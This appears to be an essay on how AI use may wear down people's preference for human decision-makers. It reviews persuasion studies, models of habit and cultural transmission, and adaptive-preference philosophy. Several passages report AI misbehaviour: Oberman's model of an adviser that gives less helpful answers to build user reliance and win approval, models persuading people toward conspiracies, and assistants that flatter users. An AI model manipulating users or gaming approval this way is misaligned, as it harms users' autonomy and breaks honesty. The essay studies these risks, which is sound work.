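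AI can make writing seem more neutral or more extreme, depending on the task. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 100 participants in which extensive AI use led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on whether money leads to happiness. Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem more extreme. This may be because the AI in their study always started from the writer's stated position, whereas some people in the smaller trial let the AI write most of the essay. In both studies, AI made people's writing more alike.

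AI can also change what human deciders offer. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference in 2026. An earlier analysis had identified 21% of the reviews as written or heavily edited by AI. Those reviews gave scores a full point higher on average and focused less on whether the research was clear or important. An author who wanted a human reviewer could have been assigned one and still received a largely automated judgement. The same is true of a borrower whose loan officer approves whatever a program recommends. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, and warns that the more efficient teams may express values that people working without AI would not.

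It is unclear whether AI systems would push people towards machine deciders. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. Most of the models' lists of recommendations included AI, usually in first place. Changing only a job's title to a closely matched AI-related one raised the salary they predicted by about 10%. But recommending a career in AI is different from recommending that AI decide who gets a loan. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) is more relevant to that question. It compares models' answers to direct questions about algorithms and human experts with their choice of which to rely on after seeing both perform. The models had no consistent bias, as the title indicates.

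### Distrust, rivalry and better design

People seem to discount a bank chatbot's praise for the bank's own program only if they know what the chatbot is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers showed some participants the instructions that told a chatbot to persuade them. This reduced the chatbot's influence on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated two points or more on each. Labeling the chatbot as an AI made little difference.

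Other research also suggests that knowing a message comes from AI offers little protection against being persuaded by it. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not change how persuasive the messages were, though most participants believed the labels. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more open to an opposing argument when they thought it came from AI rather than a person. They may assume that a machine has no stake in the matter, but a bank that saves money on every automated decision does have a stake and has little reason to point this out.

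Competition between AI systems could cancel out some of their influence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models substantially moved belief in whichever direction the researchers chose, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. A credit union that advertises human decisions could use AI to answer a bank that advertises automated ones, but their models might not be equally persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that Anthropic's Claude models persuaded people most and xAI's Grok least.

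Competition between AI systems also helps only if the systems influence people in different ways. When Röttger and colleagues compared Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, they found no case in which two models significantly distorted readers' impressions in opposite ways. If all the main assistants make human advisers seem slow, switching between them will not help. Most lenders also have the same financial reason to automate.

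Developers could instead build AI that encourages people to judge for themselves. An assistant could wait to make suggestions until the applicant had written down what she wanted, which would avoid the problem that Bhat and colleagues describe. It could also tell her when she has a right to human review. Simple instructions can work in related cases. Costello and colleagues found that telling models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them.

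Offering such an assistant as an option would probably not be enough, since most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the one that flattered them. The researchers conclude that developers will have to change the models themselves. A developer that makes this change may lose users to competitors that don't, unless regulators hold them all to the same standard.

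## Formal models in which use changes later preferences

An assistant that flatters its users, or a bank that makes its scoring program the default, changes what people do next. If what they do then changes what they want, the effect can grow even if the assistant or bank does nothing more. Economists have modelled this kind of feedback for decades in smoking, music and religion, and in 2026 several researchers applied similar ideas to AI. None of them set out to model the preference for a human decision-maker. Some model reliance or skill instead, and either can change while that preference stays the same.

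### How institutions can shape tastes

In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) reviews research from several social sciences and argues against treating preferences as fixed. Markets, firms and schools affect how people see a choice, which motives are rewarded, which social norms survive, what tasks people practise, and whom children learn from. Bowles thinks each of these effects can change people's tastes, but admits that little of the evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic.

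Bowles treats a preference as a reason for acting that a person carries from one situation to another. The loan applicant's preference has not changed if she uses the program only because her bank has made it expensive to see the officer. It probably has changed if she also stops caring whether a human decides her insurance claim, which has nothing to do with the bank.

Some people seem to carry habits of this kind from one part of life to another. Bowles describes research by Robert Karasek, who followed Swedish workers between 1968 and 1974, when many employers were redesigning jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, and the pattern was significant in eight of the nine groups he examined. People who stop making decisions at work might similarly come to care less about making them elsewhere. But these workers had not handed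 their decisions to machines, and they may have become less active without wanting less control.

Bowles also gives a model in which people copy a taste partly because it is common and partly because it benefits those who have it. Suppose the two influences have equal weight for a taste for human deciders. The effect of popularity is the share of people who have the taste minus 0.5, and the disadvantage of having it subtracts 0.2. The taste then spreads if more than 70% of people have it and dies out if fewer do. If machines improve and the disadvantage rises to 0.3, the threshold rises to 80%. A society in which 75% of people want human deciders would have kept the taste before the improvement but will lose it afterwards. Bowles also illustrates a case in which a taste becomes more disadvantageous to its holders as it spreads, and the population settles at a stable mixture.

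### A stock of past use

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, let past use affect present choices by treating it as a stock, like money in an account. In their model, a person's satisfaction at any moment is

*u*(*y*, *x*, *S*)

where *x* is how much she now uses something, *y* is everything else she consumes, and *S* is the stock left by her past use. The stock grows with use and wears off at a steady rate δ:

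change in *S* = *x* − δ*S*

The full version also lets her spend money to change the stock directly.

Suppose the loan applicant again values the officer's decision at $300 and the program's better terms at $200, and starts with no stock. After each loan she keeps four-fifths of her old stock and adds 1 unit if the program made the decision. Each unit lowers *c*, the amount she would give up for a human decision, by $40. If the bank closes its loan desk and reopens it after three loans, her stock is 2.44 and *c* is about $202. That is still more than $200, so she goes back to the officer, her stock wears off, and *c* returns to its anchor of $300.

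If the desk reopens after four loans, her stock is 2.95 and *c* is about $182. The one extra loan during the closure makes her stay with the program permanently, and her stock climbs towards 5, where *c* is $100.

This applicant thinks only about the loan in front of her, whereas Becker and Murphy's consumer takes into account how using something now will affect her later. They prove that a tipping point can exist even for someone with that much foresight. Near a level of use that would otherwise stay constant, using more today leads her to use more later only if

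(*r* + 2δ) × *A* > *B*

Here *r* is her impatience, *A* is how much a larger stock raises the value of using a little more, and *B* is how quickly extra stock loses its benefit or becomes more harmful. If the effect is strong enough, use above the tipping point keeps growing and use below it falls to nothing. Becker and Murphy point out that few people would then be light users, as is true of cigarettes.

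Research on smoking gives the model some support. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* reports estimates from an American health survey that are more consistent with addicted smokers considering the future than with them ignoring it. No comparable test seems to exist for people who delegate decisions to machines.

### What parents and society pass on

A taste can also outlast the people who hold it if they teach it to their children. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) models parents who each have one child and hold one of two tastes. The parent first tries to pass on her own taste. If she fails, the child copies a random member of the population.

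Let *q* be the share of people who prefer human deciders. Let *h* be the chance that a parent with this preference passes it on directly, and *m* the chance that a parent without it passes on her indifference. Then

change in *q* = *q*(1 − *q*)(*h* − *m*)

The preference spreads when parents who hold it pass it on more successfully than other parents pass on theirs. Copying from society favours neither taste by itself, because children adopt each one in proportion to how common it already is.

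Bisin and Verdier assume that parents love their children but judge the children's choices by their own tastes, so they want their children to share those tastes. They also assume that teaching takes effort. Parents whose taste is common can leave much of the teaching to society, while parents in a minority have to try harder. Bisin and Verdier prove that if parents in both groups make less effort as their taste becomes more common, and none when everyone shares it, neither taste dies out and the population always reaches the same mixture, whatever mixture it starts with.

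Suppose that 20% of parents prefer human deciders, and that they care three times as much about passing on their preference as other parents do. If the burden of teaching rises with the square of the effort, these parents might pass on their preference directly 48% of the time, and the others 4% of the time. The share who prefer human deciders would then rise from 20% to 27% in one generation and eventually settle at 75%. Machines' performance would affect these shares only if it changed how much parents care about passing on their preference.

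The same minority can disappear if parents need outside help to pass on their preference. Bisin and Verdier give an example in which a child takes on her parent's preference directly only when a role model outside the family shares it. A father may tell his daughter that a person should mark her exams, but fail to convince her unless she has a teacher who agrees. With the same cost of effort and the same three-to-one difference in how much parents care, the preference eventually spreads to everyone if it starts above 25% and disappears if it starts below that, as it would at 20%.

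Nobody appears to have measured which case fits the preference for human deciders. If schools, banks and hospitals automate together, the second case becomes more likely, because children will meet fewer people who could support what their parents tell them. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, list such feedback between culture and institutions among the areas where the theory has advanced most.

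The result also depends on how parents judge their children's lives. In another article, Bisin and Verdier (2001) show that if parents judge by the child's own tastes, the population ends up with a single taste. Parents who think "she'll be happy with whatever she grows up with" would not preserve a minority taste.

### Reliance on an AI adviser

In August 2026, Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, modelled a person who keeps consulting the same AI adviser. What changes is her reliance, ε, which is the share of the time that she does what the adviser recommends instead of what she would have done anyway. After each round, her reliance becomes

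ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where δ is the share of her reliance that fades, and η is the share of her remaining independence that the adviser's latest message turns into reliance. If both are 1%, her reliance approaches 50%. If none of it fades, it approaches 100%.

In each round of Oberman's model, an adviser can either give a person the most helpful answer or send her a slightly less helpful message that builds her reliance. The adviser's reward is her approval, and Oberman assumes that someone who already relies on an adviser rates the same answer more highly.

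In Oberman's example, the adviser loses 0.1 points of approval by sending a message that builds reliance, and the message turns 1% of the user's remaining independence into reliance. Complete reliance would give the adviser 1 extra point of approval per round, and the adviser values each round at 95% of the one before. Reliance does not fade during a session, so a reliance-building message in the first round adds 0.01 points, before discounting, to every later round. Over the fourteen later rounds of a fifteen-round session, the extra approval comes to about 0.097 points, which is less than the 0.1 points lost. In a sixteen-round session it comes to about 0.102, so the adviser gains by building reliance.

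With no limit on the length of the relationship, what matters is patience, meaning how much the adviser values the next round compared with the present one. Let *k* be the approval that a reliance-building message costs, and α the approval that complete reliance brings per round. Oberman proves that the adviser should never build reliance if its patience is at or below

*k* / (αη + *k*(1 − δ))

which is about 0.91 in the example. If its patience is above that level and reliance doesn't fade, its best strategy is to build reliance at the start and then stop. At a patience of 0.95, that means 64 reliance-building messages in a row, after which the user follows the adviser about 47% of the time.

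The proof concerns the best strategy for a given reward, and a real chatbot might never find that strategy. Oberman calls the equation for reliance a caricature, and the paper has no data on how quickly people come to rely on AI. But the result suggests that a company could change an assistant's incentives just by giving it a longer memory or counting approval over a longer period.

In Oberman's model, a person's goals stay the same. Oberman describes a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't work out the route alone, though she still wants to go to the same places. Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work, so the model can't be used to tell whether a preference for human deciders fades.

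### Skill and delegation together

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, published in March, let both skill and delegation change. A person's skill *s* runs from 0 to 1, and she delegates a share *p* of her tasks to an AI with a fixed skill *a*. The two change according to

change in *s* = *s*(1 − *s*)[(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ps*]

change in *p* = κ*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

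In the first equation, her skill improves when she does tasks herself and decays when she delegates, and Δ sets how strong the decay is. In the second, she delegates more whenever her work is worse than the AI's, and κ sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors *s*(1 − *s*) and *p*(1 − *p*) keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

If a person always delegates the same share, her skill settles at the same level wherever it started. When she adjusts the share according to results, Huang and Vishnoi prove there are two stable outcomes. In one she is fully skilled and delegates nothing, and in the other she has no skill and delegates everything.

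Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5, Δ is 2 and κ is 3. Two people, one with a skill of 0.55 and the other with a skill of 0.45, each begin by delegating a third of their tasks. The first sees that her own work is better than the AI's, so she delegates less, practises more and improves, and ends up doing everything herself. The second sees that the AI's work is better, so he delegates more, practises less and gets worse, and ends up delegating everything.

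A better AI leads more people to the low-skill outcome. Someone with a skill of 0.5 who starts by delegating 30% of her tasks eventually does all of them herself if the AI's skill is 0.5, but none if it is 0.7. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that, from some point on, anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI gets worse results than if she had never used it, even if her results were better at first.

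Huang and Vishnoi chose their equations partly because they could solve them, and did not fit them to data on real people. They tried several other versions of the model, including one in which people learn from the AI's work, and still found two outcomes, but in many of these cases they relied on simulations rather than full proofs.

The person in this model delegates based only on performance. Adding a control premium, a preference for deciding herself, would make her act as if the AI were less skilled than it is. In one variation of the model, Huang and Vishnoi found that underestimating the AI makes the low-skill outcome less likely. A preference for human control could therefore protect skill as a side effect, and if that preference faded, more people would lose the skill to decide for themselves.

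### Dependence that feels like a preference

In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (June 2026), Margondai, Rader and colleagues come closest to describing a change in what people want. They argue that people who use AI gradually lose the ability to do without it and find it increasingly hard to take back control. In the final stage, which they call *preference inversion*, people experience their dependence as a preference. A population in that stage might not want its independence back, and restoring it would become a political problem as well as a technical one.

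In preference inversion, a person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task well enough alone, and dismisses or denies what she has lost. Margondai and colleagues distinguish this from sensible delegation, in which a person keeps the ability or knows she has given it up.

All three conditions can hold without any change in taste. Someone who has lost her skill, like the applicant who was out of practice at choosing loans, has a good reason to delegate, and if she denies the loss, she is mistaken about her ability. The conditions also don't cover what the person wanted before. A man who never cared about choosing his own route would meet them if he could no longer read a map but insisted that he could, even though his preference hadn't changed. To detect a change in taste, researchers would have to restore the person's skill, correct her belief, and test whether she still preferred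 to delegate more than she used to.

Margondai and colleagues state their theory in words and prove nothing formally. They predict that as people delegate more, their unaided performance holds up for a while and then drops sharply, and they say a steady decline would count against this part of the theory. Testing this would require following individuals, because averages can hide sharp drops. If ten people each lose a skill suddenly, one person per month, the group's average falls by the same amount each month.

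### The objection that tastes never changed

An economist could accept all this behaviour and still deny that anyone's tastes have changed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no arguing about tastes"), Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They thought a change in tastes explains too little, because economists who accept that explanation stop looking for changes in costs, incomes and knowledge.

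Stigler and Becker give the example of a person who listens to more good music and comes to want more of it. In their account, she always wanted musical enjoyment, and listening has taught her to get more of it from each hour. The same enjoyment now takes less time, so she seeks more. They call what she has accumulated through listening *consumption capital*. Becker and Murphy developed their stock *S* from this idea, and they also describe their consumers' preferences as stable.

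The loan applicant fits this account easily. Perhaps she always wanted to feel sure that her application had received a fair hearing, and at first only an officer could make her feel that way. After some years she knows how to read the program's explanations, which details to enter and how to contest a mistake, so she feels almost as sure with the program. She would now give up only $100 for an officer, down from $300, although she wants a fair hearing as much as before.

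Stigler and Becker explain habit in a similar way. Comparing options takes time, so it can make sense to repeat an old choice. Suppose a purchase costs $100, a thorough search for the best price takes $50 worth of the buyer's time, and the price she found gets 1% worse with each purchase. By their formula, she should search once every ten purchases. The other nine times, she repeats her old choice only to save time, though it looks like habit.

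Stigler and Becker also explain why the young often change their behaviour more than the old. An older person has spent decades learning to deal with the world as it was and has fewer years left to benefit from learning something new. A 70-year-old may insist on a loan officer while a 25-year-old uses the program, even if they would want the same thing after the same experience. They say advertising changes what people believe they will get from a product, whether or not the belief is true. Stigler and Becker would presumably say the same of a chatbot that praises a bank's program.

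However, one can explain almost any change in behaviour by supposing a suitable kind of capital. Stigler and Becker acknowledge that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. To predict whether an applicant who keeps using the program will choose it next time, we may not need to know whether her past use built skill or changed her tastes. The distinction matters more when circumstances change.

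### Where the two accounts differ

One such change is withdrawing the machine. Suppose the bank shuts down its program for two years, so that the applicant deals with officers again, and then brings it back with the same advantage as before. If only her skill at using the program had changed, that skill will have faded, she will be used to explaining herself to an officer again, and *c* should be back near $300. If her taste has changed permanently, *c* will still be about $100.

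A return to $300 would fit Stigler and Becker's account without proving it, because a changed taste with an anchor would also return. A result of $100 would be harder for them to explain, provided that she had lost her skill with the program and regained her skill with officers. Researchers should therefore test both skills as well as measure the premium. They could also speed up the relearning with a short course in dealing with loan officers. If the course brings *c* back to $300 straight away, experience is a better explanation than taste.

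An experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, which Bowles describes, shows how hard the results can be to interpret. Groups of five people chose how much to contribute to a common fund. Under the usual rules, each person earned most by giving nothing. For some groups, the experimenters changed the rules so that each person earned most by giving as much as possible. After eight rounds, everyone played seven more under the usual rules. Among groups that could talk before each round, those who had played under the changed rules gave less than those who had not, and their later answers showed less concern for fairness.

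The effect of the first set of rules outlasted the rules, which looks like a change in preferences. But the other groups had spent eight rounds practising how to persuade one another to be fair, and Stigler and Becker could instead count that practice as capital. The test also took place straight after the rules changed, and Bowles says researchers do not know how long changes in preferences last once people leave the setting that caused them.

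Unrelated decisions may be a better test of whether tastes have changed. Skill with one bank's program should help the applicant with that program and perhaps with similar ones, but it should not make her care less whether a human judge hears her court case. If years of automated lending also lowered her premium for a human judge, a change in taste would be the simpler explanation, though researchers would have to check that she had not just come to believe that all machines are accurate.

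The accounts also differ on whether the change has made her better off. Stigler and Becker argue that someone who correctly foresees the consequences of using a drug, even heroin, would be worse off if others stopped her. On their view, an applicant who understands the program and takes to it is better off because she gets more of what she always wanted. But if the bank's chatbot has misled her about how the program works, she can be worse off without any change in her tastes, and accurate information should lead her to return to the officer.

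If her taste itself has changed, whether the program makes her better off depends on which taste is used to judge it. The program's terms are still worth $200 more to her than the officer's. By her old taste, having the officer decide is worth $300, so she loses $100 on each loan by switching to the program. By her new taste it is worth $100, so she gains $100. Her choice of the program shows only that she is better off by her new taste. Bowles argues that economists who ignore such changes cannot coherently judge the policies that cause them.

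Bisin and Verdier look for waste that everyone would want to remove, which lets them avoid choosing between old and new tastes. When two groups of parents with different tastes each work to pass theirs on, part of their effort cancels out. If both groups cut back by the same amount, the next generation would have the same mixture of tastes and every parent who cut back would save effort. But this approach cannot show whether a society is better off with more or fewer people who want humans to make decisions.

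A regulator deciding whether banks may close their loan desks would want to know which account is right. If customers have only gained experience with programs and lost practice with loan officers, much of the demand would return if banks later reopened the desks and people had time to relearn. If customers' tastes have changed and nothing pulls them back toward what they were, few people would use the desks even if banks reopened all of them.

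## A worked comparison of fixed and changing preferences

A regulator who assumes that people will always want loan officers as much as they do now could badly misjudge future demand for them. A small model illustrates how large the error could be. The numbers are invented, so the results show how habituation could work but aren't predictions about real banks.

### The model

Once a year, everyone in a large population applies for something small, such as a higher overdraft limit, and chooses whether a human or a program decides. Everyone knows how well the program performs, and the human is always available. Beliefs and options therefore stay the same, and only what people want can change.

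Let *g* be the program's advantage in dollars per decision. Let *v* be the average control premium. These correspond to *b* and *c* in the loan example. A person delegates when *g* is larger than her own premium. Because premiums vary around the average, the share of decisions that people delegate is

*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*g* − *v*)/3))

where exp means the number 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. If *g* equals *v*, half the population delegates. The 3 sets how much people differ, and here it puts half of them within about $3.30 of the average.

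Next year's average premium is

*v* + 0.05(30 − *v*) − 0.10*sv*

The middle term moves the premium towards its anchor of $30, closing 5% of the gap each year. If everyone stopped delegating, half the gap would close in about 14 years. The last term, habituation, lowers the premium by 10% in a year when everyone delegates, and by proportionately less when fewer people do.

A forecaster who treats preferences as fixed ignores the second equation and keeps *v* at $30. The program then gets 0.7% of the decisions when its advantage is $15 and 16% when its advantage is $25. If the advantage drops back to $15, the share returns to 0.7%.

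When the premium can change, an advantage of $15 allows two stable outcomes. In one, the premium is about $29.50 and people delegate 0.8% of decisions. In the other, it is about $12.60 and they delegate 69%. The program is equally good in both, and only the population's history determines which outcome occurs.

The tipping point between them is a premium of $15. Half the population delegates at that premium, so habituation lowers it by 75 cents a year and the anchor raises it by the same amount. At $16 fewer people delegate, and the premium climbs because the anchor raises it by 70 cents while habituation lowers it by 67. At $14 the premium falls because habituation lowers it by 82 cents and the anchor raises it by 80.

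### When the program improves for a while

Suppose the population's premium starts at $29.50 and the program's advantage rises from $15 to $25, perhaps because the bank subsidises the program. In the first year, 18% of people delegate. Habituation lowers the premium by 54 cents and the anchor restores less than 3 cents, leaving it at about $28.99. More people delegate the next year, so the premium falls faster. The table shows what happens if the subsidy ends after different lengths of time.

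| Years at *g* = $25 | Average premium by then | Share delegated at $25 | Share delegated once *g* is back at $15 | Premium in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $29.50 | 18% | 0.8% | $29.50 |
| 6 | $25.60 | 45% | 3% | $29.50 |
| 12 | $18.90 | 89% | 22% | $29.50 |
| 17 | $14.30 | 97% | 56% | $12.60 |
| Any number, premium fixed | $30.00 | 16% | 0.7% | $30.00 |

After 16 years of subsidy, the premium is $15.02, just high enough to recover. If the subsidy lasts one year longer, the premium falls below the tipping point.

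Recovery is much slower than the fall. If the subsidy ends after 12 years, the premium regains only 80 cents in the next five years, and after another 12 years it has reached only $21. About a fifth of people still delegate at first, which keeps the premium low. Researchers who ended the subsidy and measured the premium again five years later could easily mistake the change for a permanent one.

On the other side of the tipping point, the premium drifts even more slowly, taking more than 90 years to fall from $14.30 to $13. "Irreversible" here means only that the premium will not recover unless conditions change. If the government charged $5 for every automated decision, *g* would drop to $10, only 19% of people would delegate, and the premium would start rising by about 50 cents a year.

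To find every level at which the premium can settle, set the anchor's pull equal to habituation. That gives *s* = (30 − *v*)/(2*v*), and combining it with the first equation gives

*g* = *v* + 3 ln((30 − *v*)/(3*v* − 30))

where ln is the natural logarithm. For any *g* between about $14.85 and $18.56, three values of *v* satisfy this equation: the two stable outcomes and the tipping point. Above $18.56 the high-premium outcome no longer exists. An advantage of $18 would leave 3% of decisions with the program in the long run, and an advantage of $19 would leave 95%. With a fixed premium, the figures would be about 2% and 3%. But at $19 the premium would take well over a century to fall that far, so someone planning for the next ten years could ignore the difference.

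A tipping point also requires strong enough habituation. With this anchor and this much variation between people, two outcomes are possible only if the habituation number is more than two-thirds of the anchor number, or above about 0.033 here. At 0.03, an advantage of $25 still eventually lowers the premium to about $19.90, with 85% of decisions delegated, but the premium always recovers once the advantage returns to $15. The fixed-preference forecast of 16% would be far too low even though the change is reversible.

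Published models produce similar results through other mechanisms. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, found that several outcomes become possible once people's influence on one another passes a threshold. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, showed that a temporary rise in AI's benefit can cause lasting reliance on AI because people lose skill.

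### If use makes people want humans more

People might instead become more attached to human decisions the more they deal with machines. Changing the minus sign before 0.10 to a plus represents this backlash. At an advantage of $15, the premium settles at about $30.40. If the advantage then rises to $25, 14% of people delegate in the first year, but their experience raises the premium until it settles at about $33.60, with only 5% delegating. The bank would see delegation rise and then fall, and might wrongly conclude that its program had got worse.

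This version has no tipping point, because delegation now raises the premium, which discourages further delegation. The share of people who delegate also never settles at half or more, however good the program is. Whenever more than half the population delegates, backlash adds over 5% to the premium in a year, which is more than the anchor can remove. This result is partly an artefact of the model, since real people have limited money, so their premiums cannot rise forever.

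The evidence does not yet show which sign is right. In the crowdfunding experiment, use rose, and in the American panel, willingness reportedly fell, but neither study measured the premium.

### New generations

The anchor has so far stayed at $30, which assumes that the population never changes. Suppose instead that newcomers replace a sixtieth of the population each year, and that their anchor is the premium that prevails when they come of age. If that premium stays at $12.60, the gap between the average anchor and $12.60 shrinks by a sixtieth each year. After *t* years, (59/60)^*t* of the original gap remains. Half of it remains after about 41 years, when the average anchor is about $21.30.

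The earlier estimate that replacing half of all adults takes about 31 years was based on almost the same rate, but with all deaths occurring in the older generations. Here some of the newcomers die too, so the change takes longer.

Once the anchor has moved, taking the machines away no longer restores the old preference. A population that stopped delegating at the start would eventually return to a premium of $30, but one that stopped after 41 years would return only to $21.30. The program's advantage also has to fall further before the premium begins to recover, to below about $10.60 after 41 years compared with $14.85 at the start.

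Holding the newcomers' anchor at $12.60 favors the human deciders. As long as anyone delegates, the average premium stays below the average anchor. If each new generation took the latest premium as its anchor, the anchor would keep falling. Even the high-premium outcome would gradually disappear, though over centuries. If children learned the preference from their parents instead of from current practice, the anchor could stay near $30 indefinitely.

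### Which numbers have evidence behind them

The rate of replacement is the best-supported number in the model, because it follows roughly from how long people live as adults. Researchers can also measure *g* where decisions have a score, as crowdfunding bets do, but they have much more trouble with decisions such as parole.

There are only indirect measurements of *v*, such as the bets on quiz answers, where the alternative was another person, and the hypothetical choice of a perfectly safe robotaxi. The premium for one decision is also a poor guide to the premium for another. Wheeler and colleagues cite research on hundreds of work tasks, in which workers often wanted more human involvement than technical experts thought necessary, and the amount they wanted varied considerably by task. A serious version of the model would need separate values of *g* and *v* for overdrafts, diagnoses and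 prison sentences.

Nobody appears to have estimated the anchor, the speed of return to it or the strength of habituation, which together determine whether a tipping point exists. If habituation is 0.10, there is no tipping point when the anchor closes more than 15% of the gap each year. The effects of AI persuasion on policy opinions faded far faster than that, mostly within five to ten months. But years of habit may fade more slowly than the effect of one conversation, and a small difference would matter. At the 15% threshold, people who gave up the program completely would regain only about 8% of their lost premium in six months.

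The form of the habituation term, which takes the most dollars from the largest premiums, is also a guess. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research suggesting that making a choice changes people's preferences mainly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. If habituation works the same way, people who feel strongly about human judges would barely change, and the premium for judges might never get near a tipping point. The model also lowers everyone's premium together, even for people who never delegate. If only users got used to the program, the population could split into contented users and people who still refuse to use it.

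Assuming a fixed premium works well enough when *g* is far from *v*. If people value a human judge at $1,000 and the machine's advantage is $25, losing a tenth of the premium changes almost nobody's choice. If the advantage is $60 and the premium $30, nearly everyone delegates with or without habituation. The assumption is also reasonable over a year or two, or where the pull of the anchor is much stronger than habituation. With habituation at 0.01 and an advantage of $25, the share settles at 23%, fairly close to the 16% that a fixed premium implies. The assumption is least safe in forecasts covering decades in which the machine's advantage rises almost to the level of the premium, which may be the case for many decisions that AI will soon be able to make.

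### Whether the change is a loss

As in the loan example, the answer depends on which premium counts. At the lower outcome, a delegated decision leaves a person with an average premium worse off by $15 if measured by her original premium, but better off by $2.40 if measured by her changed one. (People who delegate tend to have below-average premiums, so their figures are somewhat better.) The choice of premium matters only when the program's advantage is between $12.60 and $30. Above that range the machine is better by either premium, and below it the human is.

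The arithmetic cannot settle this. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories but would want more of them once they had made him a believer. Showing them to him scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his later ones. Bob seems wronged, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same numbers. Likewise, the figures of −$15 and +$2.40 would be the same whether a bank's chatbot had worn people down or they had got over a groundless fear.

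Judging by the original premium protects people from anyone who profits by changing what they want. A bank that closed its loan desk could not justify this by saying that customers had stopped asking for it. The philosopher Jon Elster made the classic case for distrusting preferences shaped by circumstances in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argues that the fox's distaste hardly justifies giving the grapes to someone else, since he dislikes them only because he believes he cannot have them.

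The people in the model differ somewhat from the fox because they could have had a human decision every year by giving up the program's advantage. Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes Elster's test for wants that necessity did not shape, which is that the person must be free both to do what she wants and not to do it. The lower premium in the model passes this test, but it would fail if the bank had closed the desk.

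Elster also expects adaptive preferences to reverse when circumstances do. For example, someone may prefer the city while living there and the country after moving. Changes that come from learning tend to last, but how long a change lasts does not reliably show what caused it. In the model, the change in preferences reverses if automation is cheap for 12 years but not if it is cheap for 17, even though habituation causes the change in both cases and nobody learns anything.

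Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, proposes a different test. Colburn argues that an adaptive preference is objectionable when it results from covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains it. Someone who decides that insisting on loan officers costs her too much, and trains herself to stop minding, is not covertly influenced. She has shaped her own character, and that can make her more autonomous. Habituation fits neither description well, because it usually happens without a decision, but people can know that they have got used to something and stay used to it.

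Judging by the original premium also has a serious weakness, because it makes no allowance for people changing their minds. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought, and then keeps encouraging them. An applicant who once insisted on an officer because officers favoured people like him may be right to have stopped. Someone born after the change never held the $30 premium, so using it would mean judging her life by her grandparents' preferences.

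Her present premium is at least her own, but people can be content with very little. Amartya Sen, an economist, illustrated this with a 1944 health survey, recounted by Nussbaum, that was taken near Calcutta the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 45.6% of widowers rated their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows in India tend to be especially deprived of food and health care. A government that relied on these answers would have helped the wrong group. Elster's fox had wanted the grapes first, but Sen's cases include people who never wanted what they lacked, and a generation raised without loan officers would be more like the widows than the fox.

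Nussbaum thinks adapting is sometimes good. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she thinks people are usually better off dropping ambitions they cannot achieve. For her, adapting is a problem when people stop wanting something they have a right to, and judging that requires an account of which things those are. A customer who no longer cares who sets his overdraft limit seems to have lost about as little as a short man who gives up on professional basketball. A defendant who no longer expects a judge to listen to him may have lost something he was owed, even if he is content. People who disagree about whether there is a right to a human hearing will therefore disagree about whether the defendant's change is a loss.

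Informed reflection is one way to defend a changed preference without trusting every preference people have. If someone knows how her premium fell and what she gave up, and still approves of the result, it is hard to see who is entitled to overrule her. Kanwal and Tran accordingly want AI systems to support changes in values that people endorse on reflection and that do not come from manipulation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies how people's judgements about allocating kidneys shift over time, also treats the reasons for a change as decisive. A later judgement deserves more weight if it is better considered, and may deserve less if the person has stopped considering some of the information.

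Nussbaum describes a strict version by the philosopher Richard Brandt, in which a desire is rational if it survives clear, repeated reflection on the established facts, without the influence of anyone prestigious or a reward for either answer. She objects that Brandt reaches his conclusions only by bringing in his own values, for instance about how much a person should care what her parents think.

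Brandt's procedure has a simpler problem in the model, where there are no mistaken beliefs for it to correct. Everyone already knows how well the program performs, and two people with premiums of $30 and $12.60 can agree on every fact. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the general point that asking what people would want if they were better informed deals with mistaken beliefs but not with real changes in values.

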